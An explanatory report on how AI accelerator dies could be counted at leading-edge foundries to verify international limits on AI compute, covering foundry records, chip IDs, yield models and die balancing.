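# Counting AI accelerator dies at leading-edge chip foundries

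## What is an AI accelerator die, and why count dies at the foundry?

An AI accelerator is a processor built or used mainly to train and run AI models in data centers. The part that computes is a die, a thin rectangle of processed silicon no bigger than a large postage stamp. A handful of contract manufacturers make almost all of these dies, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them. If governments agree to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train AI models, they will need to know how much computing power exists. Several people who have drafted such agreements would start by counting dies at the factory.

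The accuracy of the count is less certain, because it depends on what the manufacturers record, how many of the dies work, and whether the customer who ordered them told the truth about their purpose.

### From design to server

The company that designs an accelerator usually doesn't own a factory. Instead, it hires a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia, AMD and Apple all do this, according to *Vzestup čipů z Číny* (2026) from the Czech technology site Cnews.cz. The designer's final output is a set of files that specify every shape on every layer of the chip. Handing those files to the foundry is called the tape-out, named after the magnetic tape that once carried them.

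A mask shop uses the files to make the mask set, the patterned plates used to print the design onto silicon layer by layer. A leading-edge design needs dozens of masks, and the set costs millions of dollars. The largest foundries make most of their own masks. The foundry then prints the design on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across, in a factory called a fab. A wafer spends roughly three months there while machines add, pattern and etch one layer after another. One wafer holds about sixty of the largest AI dies, or several hundred dies of the size used in phones.

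Foundries call each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and name it in nanometers. The number is a label and does not give the size of every feature (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). "Leading edge" here means the 7 nm class and anything smaller.

Once the wafer is complete, technicians test each die with fine probes, and a saw cuts the wafer apart. Working dies then go into packages. A package is the finished component that holds one or more dies and connects them to a circuit board. In most AI accelerators, it also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. TSMC does most of the packaging of advanced accelerators itself, using a method called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found no alternative to CoWoS of comparable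 scale. Outside companies, known as OSATs ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"), do a lot of other packaging and testing. Counterpoint Research (2025) credited ASE, a large Taiwanese OSAT, with the largest part of that sector's growth in late 2025. Server makers then mount the packages on boards, build the boards into servers and ship the servers to data centers.

The records for one accelerator can be spread across several companies. IDC (2026) treats foundry work, mask making, and outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) as separate lines of business. Even when TSMC does all three, the designer decides what the finished product is called and how fast it is allowed to run.

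### The four manufacturers

TSMC makes chips only for other companies. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts its share of the foundry market at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72 percent a year earlier. Samsung, the South Korean electronics group, is second at 6 percent. It earns far more from memory than from foundry work, and its foundry also makes the group's own phone processors. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, has 5 percent. Sanctions keep SMIC from buying the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that its rivals use to print their finest patterns, so it uses older equipment. For the second quarter, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9 percent and SMIC at 5.4 percent.

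Intel, the American processor maker, appears in neither ranking. Its fabs mostly make Intel's own products, though it is trying to win outside customers. Its absence from the rankings does not mean it cannot make leading-edge chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung each had a 2 nm product of their own on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first.

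These are shares of revenue from every kind of foundry work, including cheap chips made on old process nodes, so they can't tell us how many AI dies were made. TSMC's accounts are a little more specific. In the third quarter of 2026, 79 percent of its wafer revenue came from 7 nm and smaller nodes, and 68 percent of its total revenue came from "high-performance computing", a category that Market Business News notes is wider than AI.

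### Four things that "counting chips" can mean

Because "chip" is a loose term, someone who asks how many AI chips a foundry made last year might want the number of wafers it started, the working dies it got from them, the finished packages, or the packages' combined computing power. The numbers of dies and packages are nearly equal for phone processors but differ for many recent accelerators, because designers have begun to put two large dies into one package and sell the pair as a single processor, as Nvidia does in its Blackwell generation.

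In a made-up order for an accelerator of that kind, the foundry starts 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, or 60,000 dies in total. The yield, which is the share of dies that work, is 70 percent, and the whole count is sensitive to it. The packager pairs up the 42,000 good dies and ruins some in assembly, which leaves 20,000 packages. Each package in this example performs 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

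*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures computing power in "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator that performs 989 trillion such operations per second. By that measure, each package in the example equals about two and a half H100s.

| What one counts | Result for the same order |
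|---|---|
| Wafers started | 1,000 |
| Working dies | 42,000 |
| Finished packages | 20,000 |
| Computing power | about 50,600 H100-equivalents |

Counting each of the 42,000 dies as an accelerator would more than double the true number, and counting each of the 20,000 packages as one H100 would miss 60 percent of the computing power. The H100-equivalent total in the last row can also change without any change in the fab or the other rows. Designers sort working parts by quality, a practice called binning, and sell the weaker ones as slower products. If a quarter of these packages ship with a fifth of their computing units switched off, the total drops to about 48,000 H100-equivalents.

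Different companies also hold different figures. The foundry knows how many wafers it started, whoever probed the dies knows how many worked, and the packager knows how many packages came out. Computing power depends on the designer's specification. A "foundry count" in the strict sense is a count of wafers and, where the foundry does its own testing, of working dies. Calculating anything further down the table requires figures from other companies.

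An agreement has to choose among these units, and its drafters can easily leave the choice open by accident. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow a cap on "total annual production of AI chips", and it defines AI chips as specialized integrated circuits, which suggests dies. Its limit on unmonitored clusters is in H100-equivalents, and an H100 is a finished package. Under the production cap, a two-die accelerator could therefore count as one chip or two. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an annex would have to define the term more precisely. A cap on dies or packages would also reward designers for making each one more powerful, so computing power is probably the unit that matters, although dies are what one can physically count.

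### Why start at the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Six include some way of tracking chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is a good example because it is written as a treaty. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs. Article VI covers chip production. A Coalition Technical Body would monitor the plants, and this would "start with fabrication" of both the processor dies and HBM. It would then follow the chips through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until their installation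 in a declared data center. The treaty would presume approval for sales between member states and denial for sales to outsiders. The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could also cap yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling accelerators and then leaving the agreement to race ahead.

The second paragraph is the strictest provision. It requires AI chip production to stop wherever tracking is not feasible or not in place, until the Technical Body is satisfied. A foundry would therefore have to be able to account for its dies to keep making them.

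The first reason to count dies at the foundry is that there are few plants to monitor. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced AI processor dies at around 90 percent. TSMC made most of these on its 5 nm family of nodes, which they think probably runs in two or three plants. A cheater would also find it hard to set up production elsewhere. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the EUV machines, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret fab could not produce frontier AI chips today because such a plant would be too large and too complex to keep secret. China is harder to monitor because, as Scher and colleagues concede, its domestic supply chain makes notable accelerators without EUV. Its fabs are not secret, but it would be difficult to get the government to open their production records.

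Accelerators are also harder to track after they leave the foundry. Koopmanschap and Barten report figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Epoch's catalog of data centers covered facilities that hold 15 percent of the chips. Epoch searched only for large sites and used only public sources, so a government with subpoenas would do better. Still, all of these chips had passed through a few foundry buildings one or more years earlier.

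Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor tracking chips over looking for data centers. They argue that covert data centers may be hard to detect, and that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a cheater would not need a conspicuous data center.

A count at the foundry covers only dies made after the counting begins, so inspectors still have to find the millions of accelerators already in the world by other means. Because production is concentrated in a few foundries, inspectors have few places to look, but this does not guarantee that they will get an accurate count there.

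### What would make a count reliable

A reliable count would have to be complete, correctly labelled, accurate to a stated margin, and checkable by someone who does not trust the foundry. A count can meet only some of these requirements.

A complete count includes every AI accelerator die from every fab that can make one. It covers dies a company makes for itself, which never appear as foundry orders, and dies from foundries that refuse to take part. Even an accurate count of TSMC's output would be incomplete without SMIC's.

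Labelling a die as an AI chip is harder than it looks. In their notes on Article VI, Scher and colleagues call AI chips "easily differentiated" from phone chips made by the same processes, because of their large HBM capacity and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. A page earlier, they describe how difficult it is to discern a chip's function from its outward characteristics. Both statements can be true at different stages of production, because the HBM is added at packaging. Before then, the only sign of it on the wafer is the circuitry that will connect to it, and an inspector would need the design, or a good microscope and some time, to recognize that circuitry. For data centers, Scher and colleagues avoid drawing a line between AI chips and other chips by adding up the computing power of a whole cluster and monitoring anything above 16 H100-equivalents. This approach doesn't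 work in a fab, which has no cluster to measure. Even the most drastic alternative, a ban on new AI chips, would not remove the problem, since someone would still have to confirm that the fabs weren't making any.

The draft's thresholds give a rough idea of how accurate a count must be. In the invented order above, a 1 percent error in the packages is 200 packages, or about 500 H100-equivalents, some thirty times the size of the largest cluster that could go unmonitored. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, the threshold above which they would ban training runs, while 500 would need a little over three weeks. The 200 packages would have to end up in the same hidden room, with servers, networking and power, and most counting errors come from scrap or bad bookkeeping rather than theft. But the order was only 1,000 wafers, and the same percentage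 error across more wafers would involve more packages. Because an error that is acceptable in ordinary accounting could hide a violation, the count has to include a margin of error and some account of where the missing dies could have gone.

A treaty needs more verification than a company's annual report provides. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping an agreement, and they assume that the cheater is a state with money and skill. A foundry's own spreadsheet isn't enough to catch such a cheater, because a dishonest one would look the same as an honest one. Most of the checking would also have to happen in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Scher and colleagues think an arrangement similar to Taiwan's nuclear inspections could work for chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors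 from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

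## What do a foundry's records say about each die it makes?

Foundries keep detailed records so they can bill customers, tell them when their wafers will arrive, and find out which machine ruined a batch. These records weren't designed to distinguish AI dies from other dies, so an inspector would have to infer from them which dies are for AI.

Customers already see many of these records. TSMC gives its customers online access to tape-outs, wafer yields and test results, and updates the status of their wafers three times a day, from fabrication to shipping. USJC, a Japanese foundry that makes older kinds of chip, lists the contents of its customer portal in more detail: mask-making status, lot history, scrap, electrical test results and shipments. Samsung, Intel and SMIC presumably keep similar records, since it would be hard to run a fab without them.

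A lot is a batch of up to 25 wafers that travel through the fab together in a sealed carrier. Suppose an invented designer, Alder, places the order from the earlier example, for 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each. The foundry splits the order into forty lots, and this example follows one of them, lot K3F07, through the full set of records.

### The contract and the design file

The first record is the contract, which typically gives the customer's legal name, the process node, the prices and any production capacity the customer has reserved. The two sides can agree on all of this before the chip is designed. An inspector who read Alder's contract would learn that Alder is buying 5 nm wafers, but probably not what they are for.

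The customer may also be an intermediary acting for the chip's designer. Europractice, the European service that published *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026), books foundry runs for universities and small companies. Foundries vet their customers partly because the designer may be someone else.

The foundry receives the design file at tape-out. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in*, the file holds the shapes on each layer and their hierarchy, meaning the way small blocks of circuitry nest inside larger ones. The foundry's software checks the shapes against the rules of the process node, and the mask shop then works from the approved file. The file fully specifies the design, including the size of the die, which for Alder is 25 by 32 mm. It doesn't specify quantity, so Alder would send the same file for ten dies or a million.

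The file shows the chip's function only implicitly. An engineer who studied Alder's file would notice the same matrix-multiplying block repeated across most of the die and could compare it with designs the foundry had made before, though the rule-checking software doesn't need to do either. Tom's Hardware concludes that TSMC can't determine at any point who developed a chip or where it will end up, which is fair about the destination but probably too strong about the design.

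### Mask sets

A lithography machine prints one layer by projecting a mask's pattern onto a small rectangle of the wafer, then moving the wafer and repeating the exposure until the whole wafer is covered. Each layer has a different pattern, so it needs its own mask. Together these patterns are the chip's design, so Alder's mask set can print only Alder's chip, and no other company's set can print it.

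The rectangle can be at most 26 by 33 mm, the standard exposure field, and the standard mask is 6 inches square (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*). The machine's optics shrink the pattern fourfold, so a full field takes up 104 by 132 mm of the mask, nearly all the usable space. This limits an ordinary die to 858 square millimeters. Alder's die is 800 square millimeters, so each exposure prints only one. Eight phone processors of 100 square millimeters each would fit in the same field. An inspector who has the mask layout therefore knows how many dies each exposure adds to the wafer.

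One exception to this limit is a processor sold by Cerebras, an American company, that takes up most of a wafer. According to *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), the fab repeats a 525-square-millimeter pattern across the wafer, then uses an offset mask to print wiring that joins the patterns. The paper gives the area of the result as 46,255 square millimeters, all of which would count as one die.

The newest EUV machines, called High-NA, can print finer features, but the mirrors that make this possible halve the field, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*. The resulting field is 26 by 16.5 mm, too small for Alder's die. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that Intel was already using High-NA machines for laptop chips, and that ASML planned 12-inch masks so the machines could also print the largest data center dies.

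The number of mask sets is a poor guide to the number of designs. When engineers find a fault in the first silicon, the designer corrects the file and orders new masks, either a whole set or only those for the layers that changed. Electronic Design's *Share and Share Alike Among Wafers* cites research that found 61 percent of designs need at least one such revision, though the article dates from the 90 nm era and the rate may have changed. A foundry may also make a duplicate set to print the same design in a second fab. If Alder's first version has a fault and its corrected version goes into two fabs, the mask shop's records could contain three sets for what Alder considers one product.

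Several designs can also share one mask set. Because masks are expensive, foundries run trial wafers on which many customers share the exposure field. TSMC calls its service CyberShuttle and advertises savings of up to 90 percent on prototypes. Tower Semiconductor's *Multi-Project Wafer (MPW) Shuttle Program* divides each field into as many as sixteen tiles. For TSMC's 7 nm run of April 2026, Europractice asked for a signed quote or purchase order by February 6 and the final design file by April 5. Tape-out followed on April 7, with shipment expected on August 6.

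A shared run is a bad way to make accelerators in secret. Tekmos' *Reducing the ASIC NRE*, a chip supplier's guide to costs, puts the output of a shared run at about 50 parts, or at most a few hundred if the customer buys extra wafers. A die the size of Alder's would also leave no room for other customers' designs.

Shared mask sets are used for more than trials, and when one is used, the wafer order alone doesn't show how many dies of each design were made. *The New Small Wheel electronics* (2023) describes a shared set for a particle detector at CERN, whose chips GlobalFoundries made on 200 mm wafers. Each wafer carried 113 dies of one design, 66 of a second, 62 and 65 of two versions of a third, and 65 of a fourth, along with chips for another part of the experiment. The paper adds that the number of usable dies depends on how the wafer is cut, since a saw line that frees one design may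 run through its neighbor.

Even with a dedicated set, the mask record doesn't include the number of wafers printed. A mask is like a stencil, and printing doesn't use it up. The set that prints Alder's 1,000 wafers could print 10,000 with some cleaning and repair, and the mask shop's order would look the same. To count the dies, an inspector has to find out which wafers the fab exposed with those masks.

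The mask order is still strong evidence that a design exists, because nobody can mass-produce a leading-edge die without paying for a mask set. An inspector with a complete list of mask sets could ask what each one is for, which would take much less time than asking about every wafer.

### The lot's history

Alder's wafer order gives the quantity, the delivery date, and the product code, which can be used to find the mask set. The fab may not fill the order as placed, but the lot history records the outcome. The fab keeps this history in its manufacturing execution system, the software that sends each lot to its next machine and logs what happened there.

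These histories are long. Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026) puts the number of process steps at more than 1,400. For K3F07, the history would list the machines that handled the lot, the time, the settings and, for each lithography step, the mask. It links the design, the date and the number of wafers. It is also the hardest record to fake in full, because the machines keep their own logs.

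The weakness of tracking wafers by lot is that lots can split. Suppose that at step 600 engineers find a badly printed layer on six wafers of K3F07 and send them back for rework as a separate lot, while the other nineteen wait or go ahead. Siemens warns that tracking data can disappear when a lot splits. It sells software for this problem and may exaggerate it, but the problem is real. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability* quotes the head of another software company on wafers that leave the main lot for extra processing or rework. To keep track of such wafers, the fab uses an identifier on each wafer, usually 18 characters marked into the silicon by laser. It can then still recognize the six wafers when they rejoin the lot.

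Individual dies first appear in the records at electrical test. The prober, the machine that runs the test, assigns each die a bin code, which shows whether it passed and how well. The result is a wafer map, a grid with one entry per die. SEMI (2024), the chip industry's trade association, publishes a standard called E142 for the data in such maps. In Critical Manufacturing's software, a map in that format can contain the bin code, a unique identifier for each position, the measurements, and a record of where each die went when a machine moved it off the wafer.

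K3F07 has 24 maps, because one wafer broke in the fab, with 1,440 entries in total. If 42 dies pass on each wafer, the maps show 1,008 good dies. The maps are the most useful record for a count, but Alder defines the bin codes, so "Bin 3" might be a slower version of the accelerator or a part that Alder plans to throw away.

A map can also be hard to match with later records. In April 2026, SEMI explained that the die coordinates in test data depend on the prober and its program, and probably don't agree with the standard coordinates that assembly machines use. SEMI was working on a method to convert between them. The mismatch doesn't change how many dies passed, but it can link test results to the wrong die.

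The scrap log lists each missing wafer with a date and a reason. Its two entries for K3F07 are wafer 9, which broke at step 900, and wafer 17, which engineers cut up after testing to look at a defect. An entry doesn't prove that anyone destroyed the silicon, because a wafer that somebody wrote off and carried out of the building would have the same entry. A wafer listed as broken at step 900 is worthless unless someone secretly puts it through the remaining 500 steps, on machines that log what they process. A tested wafer such as number 17 has 42 finished accelerator dies on it, so an inspector should worry most about scrap from the end of the line.

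The other 23 wafers leave the fab with 966 good dies, enough for at most 483 two-die packages. The shipping record gives the date, the quantity and the delivery address, which is often a packaging plant and may have no connection with Alder's customers. The invoice repeats the quantity and adds the price and the payer's name. If Alder pays by the wafer, as foundry customers commonly do, the invoice lists only the 23 wafers, not the dies.

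The finished product's user is not listed in any of the nine records. TSMC acknowledges in its annual report, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits our visibility" into who uses the final products. The foundry has Alder's full design but relies on what Alder told it about the chip's purpose.

### Electronic chip IDs

After a saw cuts the wafer apart, a die no longer carries the wafer's laser mark, so many designs include an electronic chip ID, a number written permanently into the die. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the test program usually writes this number during electrical test, after the fab has finished the wafer and before the wafer is cut. The number records the lot, the wafer, the die's position on it and the test program. It is stored in one-time programmable memory, often made of tiny fuses that the tester can blow but not restore.

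One published example gives the format bit by bit. Nvidia's Tegra processors, which go into cars, robots and consumer devices, have a 64-bit identifier, and the source code of U-Boot, a program that starts up small computers, explains how to assemble it from the fuses:

| Field | Bits |
|---|---|
| Chip type | 4 |
| Vendor | 4 |
| Fab | 6 |
| Lot | 26 |
| Wafer | 6 |
| X position | 9 |
| Y position | 9 |

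The lot field holds a five-character code of digits and letters. There are about 60 million such codes, so they fit in 26 bits, which can store 67 million values. If Alder used this layout, a die from wafer 14 of K3F07 would carry the lot code as the number 33,751,735, then 14, then its column and row. Anyone who could read the fuses years later could trace the die to one place on one wafer. Nvidia's driver in the Linux kernel lists fuses for the same details. Neither source covers Nvidia's data center accelerators, but the company probably tracks its most expensive chips at least as closely as its cheap ones.

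A tester can easily read the number through the chip's ordinary pins if the designer allows it. IEEE (2013), the engineers' association, added an instruction called ECIDCODE to its standard for test ports to provide a uniform way to read the ID of a chip on a finished circuit board. IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine of the association's American branch, put the price of the necessary tools at under $250.

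Some chips are instead identified by physically unclonable functions, which are circuits that derive a number from random variations between one piece of silicon and the next. Semiconductor Engineering reports that designers have been turning to these circuits, and that the memory used for chip IDs is becoming unreliable on advanced process nodes. The number is hard to forge, but it doesn't contain the die's lot or position, so an inspector can use it only if someone recorded it at the factory. Designers can still store IDs in memory, however. New Electronics' *eMemory's security-enhanced OTP qualifies on TSMC N5 process* reports that one-time programmable memory is available for TSMC's 5 nm node. An outside company supplies it as a block that designers can add to their chips, which suggests that the designer rather than the foundry decides whether a die can hold an ID.

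### Does TSMC have a list of every die?

If every accelerator die has an ID and the foundry has kept a complete list of the IDs, inspectors could compare the list with what they find in data centers. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya argues that this list exists, and wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Despite the title, he writes in the essay that TSMC has such a record "in all likelihood". He infers this from the IEEE standard and from a foundry's need to track its own production, and cites no TSMC document.

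The standard supports him less than he suggests. IEEE calls the ECIDCODE instruction "new, optional", and the use of any IEEE standard is voluntary. The standard also covers only circuits on the chip and the means of reading them, so it isn't evidence of what anyone keeps in a database. In 2013 the chair of the group that wrote it told IEEE-USA InSight that most digital chips might have IDs five years after the standard gained a foothold. SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips*, an older article, describes chip IDs as "far from universal" but fairly well established in complex devices such as processors. AI accelerators are among the most complex chips, so most of them probably have IDs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), however, treats a unique physical identifier as something policymakers could arrange to have added during production,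 though it may be referring to a more tamper-resistant mark.

TSMC's website gives better evidence for Cankaya's view than he does. TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management* explains that tracing by lot and wafer is no longer enough for packaging, and that the company maps each die back to its position on the original wafer. Every package gets its own two-dimensional barcode, which staff can use to look up the source wafer position, bin codes, machine logs and yield in a file that TSMC calls a "product resume". If TSMC packaged Alder's dies, it could trace the two dies in any of the 483 packages to their original positions in K3F07.

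This record covers the dies that TSMC packages itself, which include most but not all advanced accelerators. When a wafer goes to an outside packager, that company's files hold the rest of its history. Outside packagers can trace individual dies too. Amkor offered this to carmakers' suppliers as an "added benefit" in *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Customers* (2019), and an Amkor director later told Semiconductor Engineering that cameras scan a code on each package's base at every stage of assembly. Combining the foundry's files with the packager's is harder. SEMI acknowledges that companies' unwillingness to share information about devices had hindered end-to-end tracing. It has since published a standard for such tracing, which SEMI (2019) describes as a set of minimum requirements.

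TSMC's page also doesn't mention electronic chip IDs, but TSMC may not need a saved list of them. If an ID consists of a lot, a wafer and a position, TSMC can work out the possible IDs from its lot histories and its knowledge of the design. K3F07 would have 1,440 possible IDs, 60 for each wafer that reached testing. The method fails if the designer scrambles the ID or bases it on random variation instead, and TSMC could assign some dies to the wrong position because of the mismatch in coordinates.

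TSMC can probably trace nearly every accelerator die it has packaged since introducing this system. Cankaya's stronger claim, that TSMC has a record of every AI chip it ever made, is a reasonable guess. TSMC's page doesn't give the system's start date or how long the company keeps the data. An inspector would need both to account for accelerators from several years ago.

Most public information about the other foundries' records comes from their customers' software, which can show that a die has an ID but not that the foundry kept a copy. SMIC makes accelerators for Huawei, whose chip design arm is HiSilicon. GitCode's *Interface List*, a guide to software for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, includes a function for reading a die ID. According to a code library on pkg.go.dev, one of these IDs can serve as the chip's unique identifier. openUBMC's *Get Chip DIEID Info* (2025) documents a command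 that reads die IDs from HiSilicon chips. Software from AMD, a TSMC customer, can report a serial number for each graphics processor, according to AMD's *ASIC & Board Static Information*, but this does not show that TSMC kept a copy.

None of this evidence concerns Samsung or Intel. Both also design some of the processors they make, and for those they decide whether the die has an ID and whether to keep the list. For outside customers' chips, an inspector would have to ask the customer whether the die has an ID and the foundry whether it keeps the list.

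## How accurately can dies be counted from wafer orders?

Someone who knows only that a foundry made 10,000 wafers of an AI chip can work out how many dies fit on them to within about 5 percent. But without the test results, an outsider's estimate of how many of those dies work can easily be off by 25 percent.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

The usual estimate is

N = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

where N is the number of gross dies (all the complete dies on the wafer, working or not), d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The term πd²/(4A) is the area of the wafer divided by the area of a die. On its own it is too high, because dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so the edge cuts through some of them. The formula removes these by subtracting the wafer's circumference, πd, divided by the diagonal of a square die, √(2A).

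Nvidia's H100 die has an area of 814 square millimeters. For a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 86.8 minus 23.4, or about 63 dies (63.48 before rounding). At that rate, 10,000 wafers hold about 635,000 gross dies.

This count is slightly too high. Fabs can't print reliably on the outermost few millimeters of a wafer, and the saw needs a narrow lane between dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components allows for 3 mm of lost edge. With that allowance, the formula gives 60.5 dies per wafer, or about 30,000 fewer dies from the whole order. Better calculators instead lay a grid of rectangles with the die's real proportions over the circle and shift it to find the best fit.

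A foundry's engineers fix the position of every exposure before production starts, so each wafer of a given product has the same known number of complete dies. An inspector who has this layout can multiply that number by the number of wafers to get the total.

### How many of them work

A speck of dust or a flaw in the printing can ruin a die. The simplest model of yield is

Y = exp(−A·D)

where Y is the share of dies without a fatal defect, A is the area of the die, now in square centimeters, and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. A·D is therefore the average number of defects per die. If defects land at random and independently of one another, exp(−A·D) is the probability that a die has none.

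Larger dies have lower yields under this model because each one has more area where a defect can fall. At a defect density of 0.10 per square centimeter, about 90 percent of 100-square-millimeter phone processors would be free of defects, but only 44 percent of H100 dies would be.

Foundries seldom publish the defect density of a node in production, so an outsider has to assume one, and the estimated number of defect-free dies depends heavily on that assumption. At 0.10 defects per square centimeter, about 281,000 of the 635,000 dies are free of defects. At 0.05, the number rises by 142,000 to about 423,000.

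Engineers often use other models because real defects tend to cluster. A scratch may put ten defects on one die and none on its neighbors, so more dies are free of defects than the simple model predicts. Murphy's model lets the defect density vary across the silicon. The negative binomial model adds a clustering parameter, α, which a foundry fits to its own test data. A low α means heavy clustering, and as α grows, the result approaches that of the simple model.

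| Model | Yield formula | Defect-free dies at D = 0.10 | At D = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (Poisson) | exp(−A·D) | 281,000 | 423,000 |
| Murphy | [(1 − exp(−A·D))/(A·D)]² | 297,000 | 428,000 |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | (1 + A·D/α)^(−α) | 321,000 | 438,000 |

The choice of model changes the result by up to 40,000 dies, much less than the choice of defect density does. None of the three models covers faults that affect a whole wafer in the same way, such as a misaligned layer or transistors that are all too slow.

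### Why more dies sell than are free of defects

An H100 die can have defects and still be sold. Nvidia designed it with 144 identical computing blocks, but the main server version of the H100 uses only 132 of them. If testing finds three faulty blocks, fuses on the die can permanently switch them off, along with nine working ones, and the customer gets the same product as if the die had been flawless. Dies with more faults can go into a cheaper version that uses 114 blocks. This sorting, called binning, makes it possible to sell many dies that yield models would count as defective.

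As a rough example, suppose that the repeated blocks take up 60 percent of the die and that a defect anywhere else is fatal. More than 12 faulty blocks on one die would be very rare at these defect densities, so a die is saleable if the other 40 percent of its area has no defects, and the yield becomes exp(−0.4·A·D). At a defect density of 0.10, the order gives about 458,000 saleable dies instead of 281,000. At 0.05, it gives about 539,000 instead of 423,000.

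The spare blocks also make the count less sensitive to the defect density, reducing the gap between the two results from 142,000 dies to 81,000. But an outsider also has to guess what share of the die can tolerate a defect. If that share were 50 percent instead of 60, a defect density of 0.10 would give 423,000 saleable dies, the same number the simple model gives for a density of 0.05 and no spare blocks. Someone who learned only the final number of dies could not tell which explanation was right.

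Designers also switch off parts of dies for reasons unrelated to defects. Nvidia designed the H20, a heavily downgraded version of the H100, to comply with US export rules for China. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia had sold about 325,000 H20s in the last quarter of 2024 and counted them as 49,000 H100-equivalents.

### What the foundry knows and an outsider must guess

Epoch assumes that 50 to 85 percent of dies pass their tests at advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. At those rates, about 317,000 to 540,000 of the 635,000 gross dies would pass.

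Estimates that work backward from sales have the same uncertainty. To estimate how many wafers a designer used, Epoch divides the number of accelerators by the dies per wafer, the die yield and the packaging yield, because a die is usually lost when its package fails. At 60.5 dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 97 percent, a million H100s require about 20,000 wafers if 85 percent of dies pass and 34,000 if only half do. A foundry could therefore make 30,000 wafers and report 24,000, and an outsider who knew that a million accelerators had been sold would have no reason to doubt either figure.

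If the foundry tests its own wafers, its wafer maps hold a result for every die, so it can count the good dies it has already made without a defect density or a yield model. Operators sometimes test a wafer twice, and the count must use only one of the results. Some dies also pass on the wafer and fail after packaging. An inspector can trace both problems through the records, lot by lot.

### Balancing the books

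An auditor would want to know where all the dies went, and could strike a balance:

made = shipped + scrapped + in stock + unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors use a similar equation for uranium and plutonium. In a plant that handles these materials as powder or liquid, the two sides rarely match exactly, because every measurement of weight and concentration has some error. Dies are easier to measure because they are separate objects that can be counted, so perfect records would account for every die.

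An invented balance for the 10,000 wafers might look like this, using the unrounded 63.5 dies per wafer:

| Where the dies are | Number |
|---|---|
| Shipped after passing the test | 380,000 |
| Scrapped after failing the test | 160,000 |
| Scrapped on 200 wafers that broke or went wrong in the fab | 12,700 |
| Used up on 100 engineering wafers | 6,350 |
| In stock on 700 finished wafers awaiting test | 44,450 |
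| In stock, tested and good | 25,150 |
| Unaccounted for | 6,350 |
| **Made** | **635,000** |

The gap is only 1 percent, but 6,350 dies could become 6,350 H100s, enough for almost 400 clusters of the largest size that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A training run using all 6,350 chips would reach the draft's threshold for banned runs in about two days.

If the missing dies had all failed the test, the gap would be mostly harmless. But in the table, 411,500 dies passed and the records show only 405,150 of them as shipped or in stock, so the missing dies had passed. An auditor should therefore balance the good dies separately, because a 1 percent gap in the total could be a much larger percentage of the dies that work.

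Even if every die is accounted for, some of those counted as failed may still work. A "failed" die is one that doesn't meet the requirements of any product the designer wants to sell. Some of the 160,000 failed dies would run with 100 computing blocks or at a lower speed, and a buyer who couldn't get accelerators legally might want them. If 5 percent were usable, the scrap would contain 8,000 such dies, more than the number unaccounted for. An inspector would need to see the test results for the failed dies and watch them being destroyed.

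### Wafers in progress, in the laboratory and in storage

The balance has to be calculated for a particular day, and because a fab runs continuously, some wafers will be unfinished on that day. The dies on them are only partly built. If "made" means wafers started, as it does for an order, these wafers count as "in stock".

Ignoring production delays creates large gaps between wafer starts and accelerator sales, even when no one is cheating. A wafer spends three months in the fab, and Epoch assumes another 10 weeks (with a range of 8 to 14) between the finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator. A wafer started in January thus becomes a product in June. If sales of a product are growing, more wafers are started each quarter than were needed for the accelerators sold that quarter. Epoch estimates that volumes of Trainium2, an accelerator that Amazon designed for its own data centers, grew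 by roughly 17 percent per quarter through 2025. At that pace, wafer starts would exceed the number needed for current sales by about a third, even if no dies were missing.

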